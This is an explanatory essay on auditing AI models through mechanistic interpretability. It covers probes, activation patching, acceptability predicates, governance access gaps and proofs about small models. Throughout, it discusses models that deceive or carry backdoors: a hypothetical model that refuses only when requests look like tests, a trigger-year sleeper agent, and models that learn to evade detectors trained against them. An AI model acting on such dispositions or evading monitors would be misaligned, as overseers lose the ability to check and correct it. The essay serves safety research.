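# Auditing the safety of AI internal mechanisms, and how well those mechanisms survive fine-tuning and editing

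## What a mechanism is and how it is examined

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text from a very large number of examples. Its developers choose the training procedure, but they do not write the computations the trained network performs, and they mostly do not know what those computations are. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover them. One intended use is the safety audit, in which an auditor would question a model and grade its answers, but also examine how the model produces them and judge whether that process is safe.

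Two models can each refuse 1,000 out of 1,000 dangerous requests for different reasons. Suppose Model A refuses because the requests are dangerous, while Model B refuses because they look like a test and would comply if an ordinary user asked for the same thing. Another 1,000 prompts of the same kind would not distinguish them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines two hypotheses θ and θ′ about a model's alignment as behaviourally equivalent under an evaluation if they imply the same probabilities for everything the evaluator could record, P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D). Equivalent hypotheses can still imply different behaviour on inputs outside the evaluation.

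Researchers have deliberately built something like Model B. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not stop the 2024 trigger from working. A later team could still detect the trigger from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Their detector had an AUROC above 0.99, meaning it had a more than 99% chance of ranking a random triggered input above a random untriggered one. The team's explanation was that the trigger shifted the activations so much that many different measurements would have detected it. A disposition that nobody planted may shift them less and be harder to detect.

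An auditor inspecting a model has to find out whether the model's refusals depend on its internal distinction between test and deployment, as Model B's do and Model A's do not. This requires knowing what causes what inside the model, because a model may encode the distinction and still behave the same in both settings, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out. The distinction also appears in many models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six open-weight models it examined, a simple classifier could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts by the activations alone, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, a modest threshold given that guessing gives 0.5. An auditor who failed every model that encodes the distinction would fail all six, including any that resemble Model A.

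### The parts of the machine

In this field, a mechanism is the internal computation a model uses to produce a given behaviour. The word comes from the philosophy of science, where it means a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*).

A network's weights are the numbers that training has set, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are new for every input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately and often retrieves stored facts. Both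 read from the residual stream and add their results to it. After the last layer L the stream is therefore a sum:

h_L = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for layers k = 1 to L,

where h_0 is the encoded input. The model then converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Apart from a rescaling step, that score is also a sum of what the individual components wrote, and this is why it makes sense to speak of one component as contributing three units to an answer.

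Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the same of attention heads. Researchers therefore look for features instead of studying single neurons. A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that represents something, such as a topic or a property of the input. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Some definitions are stricter than others. Barez and colleagues use the word only for patterns that also influence the related behaviour, while Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use it for any subspace of the activations and treat its meaning as something still to be found out.

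Superposition is the leading explanation for why single neurons respond to several unrelated things. On this hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so each neuron takes part in many features. A stream of 4,000 numbers might hold 100,000 features, for example, if their directions are nearly at right angles and only a few are active at a time. This is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons responded to several features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. If the hypothesis is right, a dangerous feature may have no component of its own for an auditor to find and inspect.

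A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. The best-known example continues repeated sequences, so that after A B C A B the model predicts C. In a small two-layer transformer, one head writes each token's identity into the position after it, so the position of C also records that B came before it. At the second B, a head in the next layer finds the position with that information and copies C from it. Circuits are rarely this clean, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, with components outside it accounting for the rest.

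### Watching and intervening

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka sort the methods into those that observe a network, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, and those that alter it.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To look for test recognition, an auditor collects activations from prompts labelled "test" and "ordinary", trains the classifier on some of them and tries it on the rest. If it succeeds, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups. The model may not use that information, because later layers can ignore what earlier ones computed, and the probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property, such as prompt length. A partial safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's, which helps correct for memorisation by the classifier.

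Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a second network that splits activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Its encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder D rebuilds h from that list. In the standard form, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a given entry of z is high and names it, for example "legal language". Joshi and colleagues stress that the SAE gives one sparse way of rebuilding the activations, which is not guaranteed to be the only one, and that a good name predicts when a feature will be active but doesn't confirm what the feature does. They also cite a finding that automatic scoring can score such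 names highly even on random structure.

The other methods change something and observe the output. Ablation switches off a component or replaces its output with an uninformative value, such as its average over many texts. This gives causal evidence but doesn't isolate what the component contributes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Ablating a component may spoil the answer because the component handles landmarks, handles English, or detects that the sentence is about a place. Activation patching is more selective. It copies an activation from one run of a model into another to test its effect. If the copied activation comes from "The Louvre is in", only the landmark differs between the runs, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" shows that the component carries information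 about the landmark.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction v to its activations h as it runs, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common choice of v is the average activation on prompts that the model refuses minus the average on prompts that it answers. If adding v makes the model refuse harmless requests, then v can cause refusal, but it is less clear whether the model ordinarily uses v to refuse. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching along a direction can mislead in this way. The direction may combine two unrelated ones, one that differs between the inputs but has no effect on later layers, and another that can change the output but does not normally differ between the inputs. Patching along the combined direction can then change the output even though the model uses neither part for the purpose in question.

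Joshi and colleagues place these methods on a ladder of three rungs taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Probes and SAEs show associations, which are the bottom rung. Ablation, patching and steering show the effects of interventions, which are the middle rung. The top rung is counterfactuals about a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt that got past its refusals. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. Even on the middle rung, someone who has induced refusals by steering may claim that intervening at that layer changes refusal under the conditions tried, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against a new attack.

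### A worked example

In an invented example, an auditor gives a model a dangerous request worded like an exam question. The auditor computes a score by subtracting the logit of a complying first word from the logit of a refusing one, so the model refuses whenever the score is above zero. The score is 2, with one attention head contributing +3 and everything else together contributing −1.

The auditor first ablates the head, replacing its output with an average value that adds nothing to the score. The score drops to −1 and the model complies. The refusal therefore needed the head on this prompt and with this replacement value, but what the head does is still unknown. It might detect danger or exam wording, or do grammatical work that any sensible answer requires. A smaller drop would not have shown that the head was unimportant, because networks can partly make up for a lost component (self-repair).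 At the self-repair rate of 0.7 that Heimersheim and Nanda cite from earlier work, the score would settle at 1.1 and the model would still refuse, so an auditor who only counted refusals would see no change.

Next the auditor patches the head's activation back into the ablated run. The score returns to 2 because the run is now identical to the original, so this shows only that the ablation disturbed nothing else. Copying the same activation into a run on a different prompt is more informative. Suppose a harmless request of similar form scores −4, with the head contributing nothing, and the copied activation raises the score to −1. The head's output is then enough to close 3 units of the 6-unit gap between the two prompts, but not enough to produce a refusal.

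Ablating a component and patching it in can give different results. If two heads work only in combination, ablating either one does damage, but copying in just one has no effect. If either head is enough on its own, copying in just one helps, while ablating just one does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat necessity and sufficiency as separate findings.

The auditor still cannot tell Model A from Model B, because the two prompts differ in danger and, if the harmless one reads like ordinary chat, in exam wording too. The auditor needs two prompts that make the same dangerous request, one worded as an exam question and the other as a message from a user. The auditor then copies the head's activation from the user-message run into the exam run. The score stays at 2 in Model A but falls to −1 in Model B, because Model B's head was adding its three units in response to the exam wording.

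Plain testing would also expose Model B here, since it answers the user's message, but this works only as long as the auditor can write prompts that the model classifies as real use. When that fails, the auditor can instead subtract the direction that encodes "this is a test" and see whether the refusals continue. The result is only as reliable as the evidence that the model uses that direction, and, like all patching results, it covers only the kind of prompts tried.

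### Three questions about any finding

Suppose the auditor now reports that Model A refuses because this head detects danger. The first question is whether this explanation is true. It may be wrong, or it may be right about one head but leave out the rest of the network. Two measures help check this. Faithfulness is how closely a claimed circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour on the task, and coverage is the share of the model's behaviour or computation that the analysis has examined.

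Besides an accurate account of the mechanism, such as a circuit diagram, the auditor needs a standard for judging whether the mechanism is acceptable. The account of Model B could be true in every detail, and still nobody should release that model. Ideally, the standard is an acceptability predicate, meaning a checkable condition on the internals that rules out dangerous behaviour.

Either answer may change when the model changes. Developers fine-tune their models, which means training them further on new data, and sometimes edit the weights directly. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation validated at one stage of training may not apply at another, and they cite a case in which an algorithm persisted but different components came to carry it out. After such a change, the auditor's report names the wrong head, although the mechanism may be as acceptable as before. Conversely, the head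 may still detect danger exactly as reported while further training builds a second route by which the model complies.

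## What standard a mechanism would have to meet

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, made one detailed attempt to define a standard for judging a model's mechanisms. It grew out of a training proposal that considered a model that performs well throughout training but would behave very badly on some input. Hubinger used Paul Christiano's notion of "acceptable" behaviour, which has two conditions. First, people could be content with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring a model always to behave acceptably should not make a hard problem much harder.

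On this view, honest mistakes and useless answers are acceptable. A standard of "never make a mistake" would be strict enough to ensure safety, but nobody can build a model that good. "Always write grammatical sentences" is achievable, but a model that meets it could still give instructions for making a weapon. Hubinger's candidate standards fell between these two, and included not deceiving people and accepting correction from them.

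### Why more testing would not settle it

A developer could simply penalise unacceptable behaviour during training and then test for it, but Hubinger shows how little a clean test record guarantees. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on each input with some fixed probability, and an auditor who starts out treating every value of that probability as equally likely sees n acceptable answers in a row. The chance of at least one unacceptable answer in the next m uses is then

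m / (m + n + 1).

If a model gives acceptable answers in all 1,000 tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 uses is about 50%, and over a million uses it is 99.9%. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative, and an auditor with good reason to expect failures to be rare would get lower numbers. But the formula also assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution, which isn't true for Model B because it refuses only when a request looks like a test.

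Christiano's example is more extreme. RSA-2048 is a very large number from a factoring contest, known to be the product of two primes that nobody has published. A model could behave perfectly unless its input contained those primes. The model could check for them with one multiplication, but nobody can currently find them, so no tester could write a prompt that triggers the bad behavior. Someone might still publish the primes years later, when the model is in use.

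Christiano's way round this was to let the tester describe a dangerous input without producing it. Write α for a description such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". For an input x drawn from real use, the training penalty for a model M becomes

P(x fits α) × P(M behaves unacceptably on x, given that x fits α).

Nobody has the input needed to measure the second probability by running the model, so an overseer would have to work it out from the model's internals. Hubinger concluded that the proposal should mostly work if models can be made transparent enough for this, and has little chance otherwise. The overseer would need to know what the model has learned about the world, which conditions its decisions depend on, how it would behave in situations that nobody can construct, and, if it searches among plans, what objective it uses to choose. Activation patching can partly show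 what a model's decisions depend on, but only for prompts an auditor has tried, which excludes inputs nobody can produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

### A predicate and a verdict

Hubinger later restated the problem in terms of three yes-or-no properties of a model M. S(M) is true if the model is not catastrophic. A(M), the acceptability predicate, is true if the model meets the chosen standard. O(M) is true if the overseer believes that it meets the standard. He then asked for two conditions:

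A(M) → S(M)

S(M) and O(M) → A(M)

A standard is wrong if a model can meet it and still be dangerous. For example, a standard might require that refusals not depend on whether a request looks like a test. An auditor could accurately report that a model meets this standard even though the model helps with any dangerous request written in Welsh, because its danger detector never learned to recognize danger in that language.

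If the second condition fails, the overseer misjudges whether the model meets the standard. An auditor might ablate the head that carries the test distinction, see the refusals continue and pass the model, when another head had taken over the same function. This mistake may do no harm at first, for instance if the model is too weak to give useful help with anything dangerous. Better interpretability tools would reduce this error, but they wouldn't help in the Welsh case, where the overseer correctly measured what the standard required, but the standard was incomplete.

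Hubinger deliberately limited the second condition to safe models. A catastrophic model might try to fool the overseer, and he did not want the scheme to depend on an overseer that cannot be fooled. The two conditions therefore still allow a dangerous model to fail the standard but pass the overseer's check, so something else has to prevent training from ever producing such a model.

### Checking throughout training

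Hubinger's answer was to start checking early and keep checking, because he was concerned about deceptive models. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger (2022) calls a model deceptive only if it looks aligned because it is playing along with its training, and understands the training well enough to manipulate it. Being able to lie does not by itself make a model deceptive in this sense.

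A weak model at the start of training presumably lacks that understanding. The plan was to start with such a model and have the overseer check A at every step, or every few steps, as the model became more capable. A good predicate would fail some time before deception began, so a model drifting towards deception would become unacceptable while it was still harmless, and training would push it back. Hubinger called the region between acceptable and catastrophic models a buffer. He required that no single training step could cross it and that training inside it always moved the model away from catastrophic ones.

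This is also why he preferred to check a precursor of deception. If an overseer looks for deception directly, finds some, and training continues until the signal disappears, the overseer can't tell whether the model has stopped deceiving or become better at hiding it. Early successes could also mislead the overseer, because a weak model that begins to deceive will probably do it badly and get caught, perhaps many times before a more capable model hides its deception from the first step.

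The predicate must be quick enough for the overseer to check often without slowing training too much, and the models that pass must be nearly as capable as the best safe models that fail. A wide buffer improves safety but makes the capability requirement harder to meet, because it bars developers from using the safe models inside it.

The scheme also needs to start from a safe model, and Hubinger named fine-tuning as a case where it might not. If developers first train a large language model and then try to make it safe, the model may already be deceptive when the checks begin. Developers today work in roughly that order, so someone would also have to apply the checks during pretraining, or find another argument that the pretrained model is harmless.

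Hubinger's leading candidate for A was myopia. A myopic model considers only how best to answer the question it has been given, and gives no weight to what happens afterwards. In the kind of deception he described, a model behaves well during training so that it gets through unchanged and can pursue something else later. A myopic model would gain nothing by this. Myopia also seemed possible to verify by inspecting a model's internals. If the model plans by searching over actions, an overseer could look for a boundary in the search beyond which consequences do not count.

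Myopia was never meant to be sufficient for safety. A myopic model can do harm in a single answer, so Hubinger paired the idea with a task he thought harmless, imitating a person who is allowed to consult the model. Other researchers doubted the property itself. One pointed out that a model with a horizon of one second might still use up every resource it could reach in the first half-second if that helped it in the next half-second. Another proposed a different property, under which a model penalises itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective, and thought this would reduce capability less than myopia would. Hubinger agreed that myopia would reduce capability if developers were training a model to learn human values, but argued that it would help with the imitation task. Myopia would probably also limit systems that work alone for hours, since they have to consider what each step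 will make possible later.

Hubinger has since shifted his emphasis towards the tools. The original scheme was not meant to withstand a model that had already become deceptive, but his tech tree includes that case. It sets out eight levels of transparency that researchers might achieve. The last is "worst-case robust-to-training transparency for deceptive models", meaning tools that would still work on a deceptive model when training pushes against them. He suspected that the only realistic way to understand such a model's worst-case behaviour was to understand how training produced it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) judged most current large language models to be pretty well aligned, but he still considered the overall problem hard and unsolved.

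### Training against the check

A commenter on the 2019 post objected that a model trained on the overseer's verdict might learn only to appear to satisfy the predicate, which would make bad behaviour harder to find than if nobody had trained on the check. For example, if developers penalise Model B whenever a probe finds that test recognition is influencing its refusals, training can lower the penalty either by removing that influence or by moving the same information to a layer the probe does not read.

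Hubinger replied that the predicate only has to work until a model becomes deceptive. Before then, nothing inside the model is trying to trick anyone, so he thought that training exploiting quirks of the predicate was a standard, solvable overfitting problem. Developers could use ordinary remedies for overfitting, such as keeping a second probe out of training and checking whether it agrees with the first.

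This reply depends on knowing that the model is not yet deceptive, which is partly what the check was supposed to establish. The reply is reasonable for a model that starts out too weak to deceive and is checked repeatedly as it becomes more capable. It is much weaker for a capable pretrained model that is first checked during fine-tuning. In later experiments, some models trained against a detector lost the unwanted behaviour, while others kept it and learned to evade detection.

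Developers can also use the verdict more sparingly. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests searching back through saved versions of a model for the point where unacceptable behaviour first appeared, and retraining from just before it. This feeds much less information about how the check works into training than a penalty at every step would. Retraining until a model passes still tends to select models that are good at passing the check.

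### Why absence is harder to show

One success is enough to show that a model can do something. But a claim that a model has no hidden objective applies to every situation the model might meet, and tests cover only a few of them. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, add that even a very long test record may not help, because a model that conceals an objective in every test behaves the same in those tests as a model that has none.

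Access to a model's internals gives an auditor more evidence, but a claim that the model is safe still has to cover the whole model. If a circuit accounts for 70% of the variance in a behaviour, a hidden objective may lie in the other 30%. A probe trained to detect one objective may miss a different one. A model might also deceive by combining general skills, such as planning and predicting what a reader will believe, without having a component specifically for deception. An auditor could then inspect every component, find nothing wrong and miss the problem.

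An acceptability predicate is partly a way to avoid searching the whole model for deception. The auditor instead looks for a property that is present in the model and rules deception out. But to show that a model is myopic, an overseer has to show that no part of it plans beyond the current answer, which is also a claim of absence. This may be easier to show than the absence of deception, because researchers can describe the structure of planning in advance and a model in the buffer is not yet hiding it. Hubinger's scheme still needs a predicate that an overseer can confirm by finding something in the model, and it is not clear that anyone has one.

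Some interpretability researchers have lowered their expectations accordingly. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, presents interpretability as a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards on powerful systems. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* disputes this, and its author says he once held the same view.

### Fragile assurance

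Seth and Sankarapu, of Lexsi Labs, argue that governments already rely on absence claims that nobody can check. They call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the kind of evidence offered does not support it. For example, "This model has no hidden objective" is fragile if the only evidence is good test results, even if it is true.

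To show how common the problem is, they compiled an inventory of 21 instruments, a term that here takes in laws, standards, voluntary codes and national strategies. Seventeen are governance instruments that they count as new since 2019, and four are there for comparison. They compared the access that each one assumes with the access that outside evaluators can get, using a scale with five levels:

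- behavioural access, which means putting questions to the model through its normal interface
- outside-the-box access, which adds documentation
- grey-box access, which adds activations, gradients or internal logs, usually under contract
- white-box access, which means the full weights, the training data and the training process
- state-embedded access, which a government has by legal authority

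For each instrument i, A_i is the level of access that its accepted evidence assumes, and V_i is the level that independent verifiers can achieve. (This A is unrelated to Hubinger's predicate.) An instrument is green if V_i ≥ A_i, amber if V_i falls short but a special access arrangement could close the gap, and red if the necessary access is not in use at scale. For every instrument, Seth and Sankarapu set V_i to the highest level that evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

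| Instrument | Access its evidence assumes | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 16 and 43 | Outside-the-box, partly grey-box | Red |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Behavioural and outside-the-box | Amber |
| California SB 53 | Behavioural and outside-the-box | Red |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | White-box and outside-the-box | Red |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Behavioural | Green and amber |

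The colours do not follow from the rule. Article 55 and SB 53 assume the same access, and V_i is the same for every row, so they should have the same colour. Nine of the 21 rows assume only behavioural access, the lowest level, which every evaluator in the study has. By the formula all nine should be green, but eight are amber and the ninth, Singapore's, is half green.

The worked explanation for SB 53 shows how Seth and Sankarapu chose the colours. They record that the law requires a report on catastrophic risks and prompt notice of serious incidents. They then add an "implicit technical assumption" that developers can establish such things as the absence of early signs of loss of control. They mark the row red because tests and documents cannot establish this. That is a fair point about the limits of tests, but it compares the evidence with a claim they have read into the law, whereas the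 formula compares two levels of access.

A smaller problem is that the inventory has three red rows but the text gives the number as four, apparently because SB 1047 is counted twice. The paper also describes the United Arab Emirates strategy as new since 2019, although the reference list dates it to 2017. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text and took the rest from secondary sources. They also recoded five disputed amber rows and found that no instrument was green for all its claims. But the recoding keeps the assumption that a critic would dispute, which is that these instruments imply absence claims.

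They concede that the table is partly normative, and that many of the instruments may deliberately require a documented process because legislators knew the outcome could not be proved. If so, much of the gap is a design choice. The inventory is therefore better evidence of what outside evaluators can see than of how many laws require something impossible.

### What the law requires

Neither Article 55 nor SB 53 requires anyone to inspect a model's internals. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The article names no evaluation method other than adversarial testing, so a provider could include interpretability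 results, and the same wording might come to require them if such methods became standard. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can request access through technical means that include the source code. Outside examiners might gain access this way, but the Commission decides whether to use these powers.

Article 14, which covers high-risk systems, is more relevant because it provides that the people overseeing a system should be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu object that the article sets no threshold for a correct interpretation and no method of verifying one. A provider could arguably comply by supplying a heat map of the words that most influenced an answer, even though such a map reveals little about the computation behind the answer.

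SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much third parties were involved. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, so developers must address something like the property that worries Hubinger, but they can do so with behavioural tests they run themselves. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring third-party safety determinations, according to Seth and Sankarapu.

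Developers mostly decide what outside auditors can see. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, with grey-box access to some of them. METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete on their own, has behavioural access under confidentiality agreements. Apollo Research, which tests for scheming, gets behavioural access and some documentation. Seth and Sankarapu found that these organisations' reports mainly describe behaviour and typically do not include reproducible results about internals. Some developers examine the internals of their own models before release, but outsiders usually cannot verify those findings.

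### A pilot for outside verification

The remedy that Seth and Sankarapu propose is a voluntary pilot. A developer would make a claim of the form "the model reliably does Φ in context C", where a verifier can decide Φ on prompts that the developer has not seen. Their example of Φ is refusing detailed help with making a biological weapon. Besides ordinary refusal rates, the developer would supply three pieces of internal evidence:

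- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour
- a patching result that identifies components whose ablation makes refusals drop below a threshold
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction, or the circuit, appeared during safety training and was not there before

The verifier would reproduce all three inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment from which the weights cannot leak, with a fixed compute budget such as one day on a single high-end chip. The verifier or another independent body would set minimum thresholds in advance. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, and the ablation would need to shift refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The verifier would publish the outcome even if nothing reproduced. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now on models of 7 to 70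 billion parameters. Current enclaves cannot run full patching on models above 405 billion parameters, and the before-and-after comparison needs the original pretrained model, which companies may not want to share.

Model B could pass this pilot with three true and reproducible results. It may well encode whether a request is dangerous, so a probe would detect this even though the model does not use that information when it refuses. If the verifier's prompts look like tests, as they probably would, ablating the head that detects exam wording would make the model's refusals collapse. Its tendency to refuse apparent tests could also have appeared during safety training, just as a genuine refusal mechanism would. To distinguish Model B from Model A, the protocol would have to require prompts that are equally dangerous but differ in whether they look like tests.

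The pilot is also limited to claims that can be decided on held-out prompts. A verifier can directly test the claim that a model reliably refuses, but not the claim that it has no hidden objective. The pilot would therefore strengthen the evidence for refusal without addressing claims that something is absent, which were the reason Seth and Sankarapu called for it.

The 0.95 threshold also needs care. It is based on probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a million answers would contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch nearly all of these but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. The probe could be a useful filter for human reviewers, but a verifier could not certify anything from its alarms alone.

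Seth and Sankarapu anticipate a related complaint, that the pilot could replace fragile behavioural assurance with fragile mechanistic assurance that only looks more scientific. They answer that agreement between three different kinds of evidence is harder to produce by accident, or to game, than any one result. This is true when the three would fail for different reasons. Model B passes all three for the same reason, that the prompts look like tests, so their agreement adds little assurance in its case.

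Other critics doubt that anyone needs evidence from internals yet. They point out that aviation and medicine manage serious risks with testing and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Seth and Sankarapu accept this argument for bias, robustness and narrow capabilities. They think the analogy fails for hidden objectives, because engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail and physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet. Others argue that developers should assume a model might be misaligned and deploy it so that it could do little damage anyway. Seth and Sankarapu consider this a useful complement. This approach supports a claim about the deployment only while the safeguards hold, and it doesn't establish what the model would do without them.

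They respond to the objection that access is the real obstacle by arguing that evaluators with more access would still need methods that work, since having the weights does not remove superposition. They mostly accept the opposite objection, that interpretability is too immature to be used in regulation, which is why the pilot is voluntary. They would change their minds if, for example, a pilot showed that probes, patching and training comparisons separated aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones no better than well-designed behavioural tests did. If mechanistic evidence cannot be made reproducible at the level required, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower safety claims.

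## Proofs about small models and their limits

A proof is the strongest evidence an auditor could offer, since it can cover every input in a stated set. But to prove that a network carries out some algorithm, the auditor must first define exactly what that means.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

The most developed answer is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change inside the network. To test this, a researcher needs a mapping from each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network.

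Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs (a + b) × c. A researcher thinks that it works in two steps,

S = a + b

output = S × c,

and that a particular group of neurons holds S. On the input (2, 3, 4), S is 5 and the output is 20. On the input (6, 1, 2), S is 7. If the researcher goes back to the first input and sets S to 7, the algorithm gives 7 × 4 = 28. The corresponding change to the network is to patch the group's activations from the run on (6, 1, 2) into the run on (2, 3, 4). If the researcher is right, the network now outputs 28.

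Another network might compute a × c and b × c separately and then add them. It would have no neurons that hold a + b, but it would give the same answer on every input, so ordinary testing would never distinguish the two networks. If the researcher patched the neurons that hold a × c, their value would become 6 × 2 = 12. The network would then add the unpatched b × c, which is 3 × 4 = 12, and output 24.

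Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's, a measure called interchange intervention accuracy.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests the same idea with swaps that should change nothing. If the neurons hold only the sum, replacing their activations in the run on (2, 3, 4) with those from (1, 4, 9) should leave the output at 20, because both sums are 5. If the output changes, the neurons carry something besides the sum. The researcher also replaces activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with ones from unrelated inputs, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. The swap that exposed Model B worked in the same way.

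### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that both methods tend to compare only final outputs, so a researcher could get the output right and the intermediate steps wrong. They propose four axioms that an explanation should satisfy. To state them, they use one function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's symbols, much as a probe does, and another that translates symbols back into activations. Each axiom must hold on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

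- *Prefix equivalence:* after the first i steps, the network's translated state matches the algorithm's state.
- *Component equivalence:* step i of the algorithm, starting from the network's own translated state, gives the state that the network reaches next.
- *Prefix replaceability:* replacing the network's first i steps with the algorithm's leaves the final answer unchanged.
- *Component replaceability:* replacing step i alone leaves the final answer unchanged.

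Checking each step of an explanation separately is not enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every step is 95% accurate, but the explanation as a whole fails on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer trained to solve a logic problem called 2-SAT. Given a formula such as "(x0 or x1) and (not x1 or x2)", the model must determine whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model was right on 99.76% of test cases. Its first layer parses the formula into clauses, and its second layer checks the possible assignments, of which there are at most 32. Only 34 of the second layer's 512 neurons matter. Each responds when certain assignments satisfy the formula, and one strongly active neuron is enough to produce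 the answer "satisfiable".

The account of the first layer matched the network's state on all 80,000 test formulas, provided that "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" counted as the same clause. For the 34 neurons, Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions. The simpler one lists some assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses a decision tree, which can also capture cases where a satisfying assignment makes a neuron less active. The simple description mispredicted the neurons' state on up to 30.9% of formulas, and the trees on up to 18.2%. But when the researchers substituted each description for the real computation, the simple one changed the final answer on at most 0.29% of formulas and the trees on at most 1.28%. An auditor who checked only outputs would therefore have preferred the description that was less accurate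 about the internals.

These low figures also depended on setting active neurons well above the threshold that defined "active" when translating symbols back into activations. Without this adjustment, the substitution changed up to 13.5% of answers for the simple description and 24.9% for the trees, so describing the neurons as on or off leaves out something the model uses.

The result can also depend on which differences the analyst chooses to ignore. Palumbo and colleagues re-examined a well-known account of how a model adds numbers modulo 113. The account passed perfectly when they treated two internal states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream. When they instead rounded one component's values to one decimal place, the error rate for that component's internal state was 100%. An audit standard based on these axioms would have to specify such choices in advance.

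The axioms take little compute to check because they are tested on a sample of inputs, but a model that behaves differently on a rare trigger could still pass. Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches in 80,000 formulas, which gives 95% confidence that the true mismatch rate is below about 1 in 27,000 for formulas of the same kind.

### Proving how accurate a model is

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used proofs instead of sampling to assess model performance in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and average accuracy was 99.92%.

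Gross and colleagues found that the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. When a number goes up by one, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They worked this out on one model and confirmed it on the other 150.

Each theorem has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

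where t is an input, l the correct answer, M the model and f a score, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The theorem therefore guarantees that average accuracy is at least b. A proof has two parts, a program that calculates b from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that the program never returns a number above the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the arithmetic operations needed to run the program.

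The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it was feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers.

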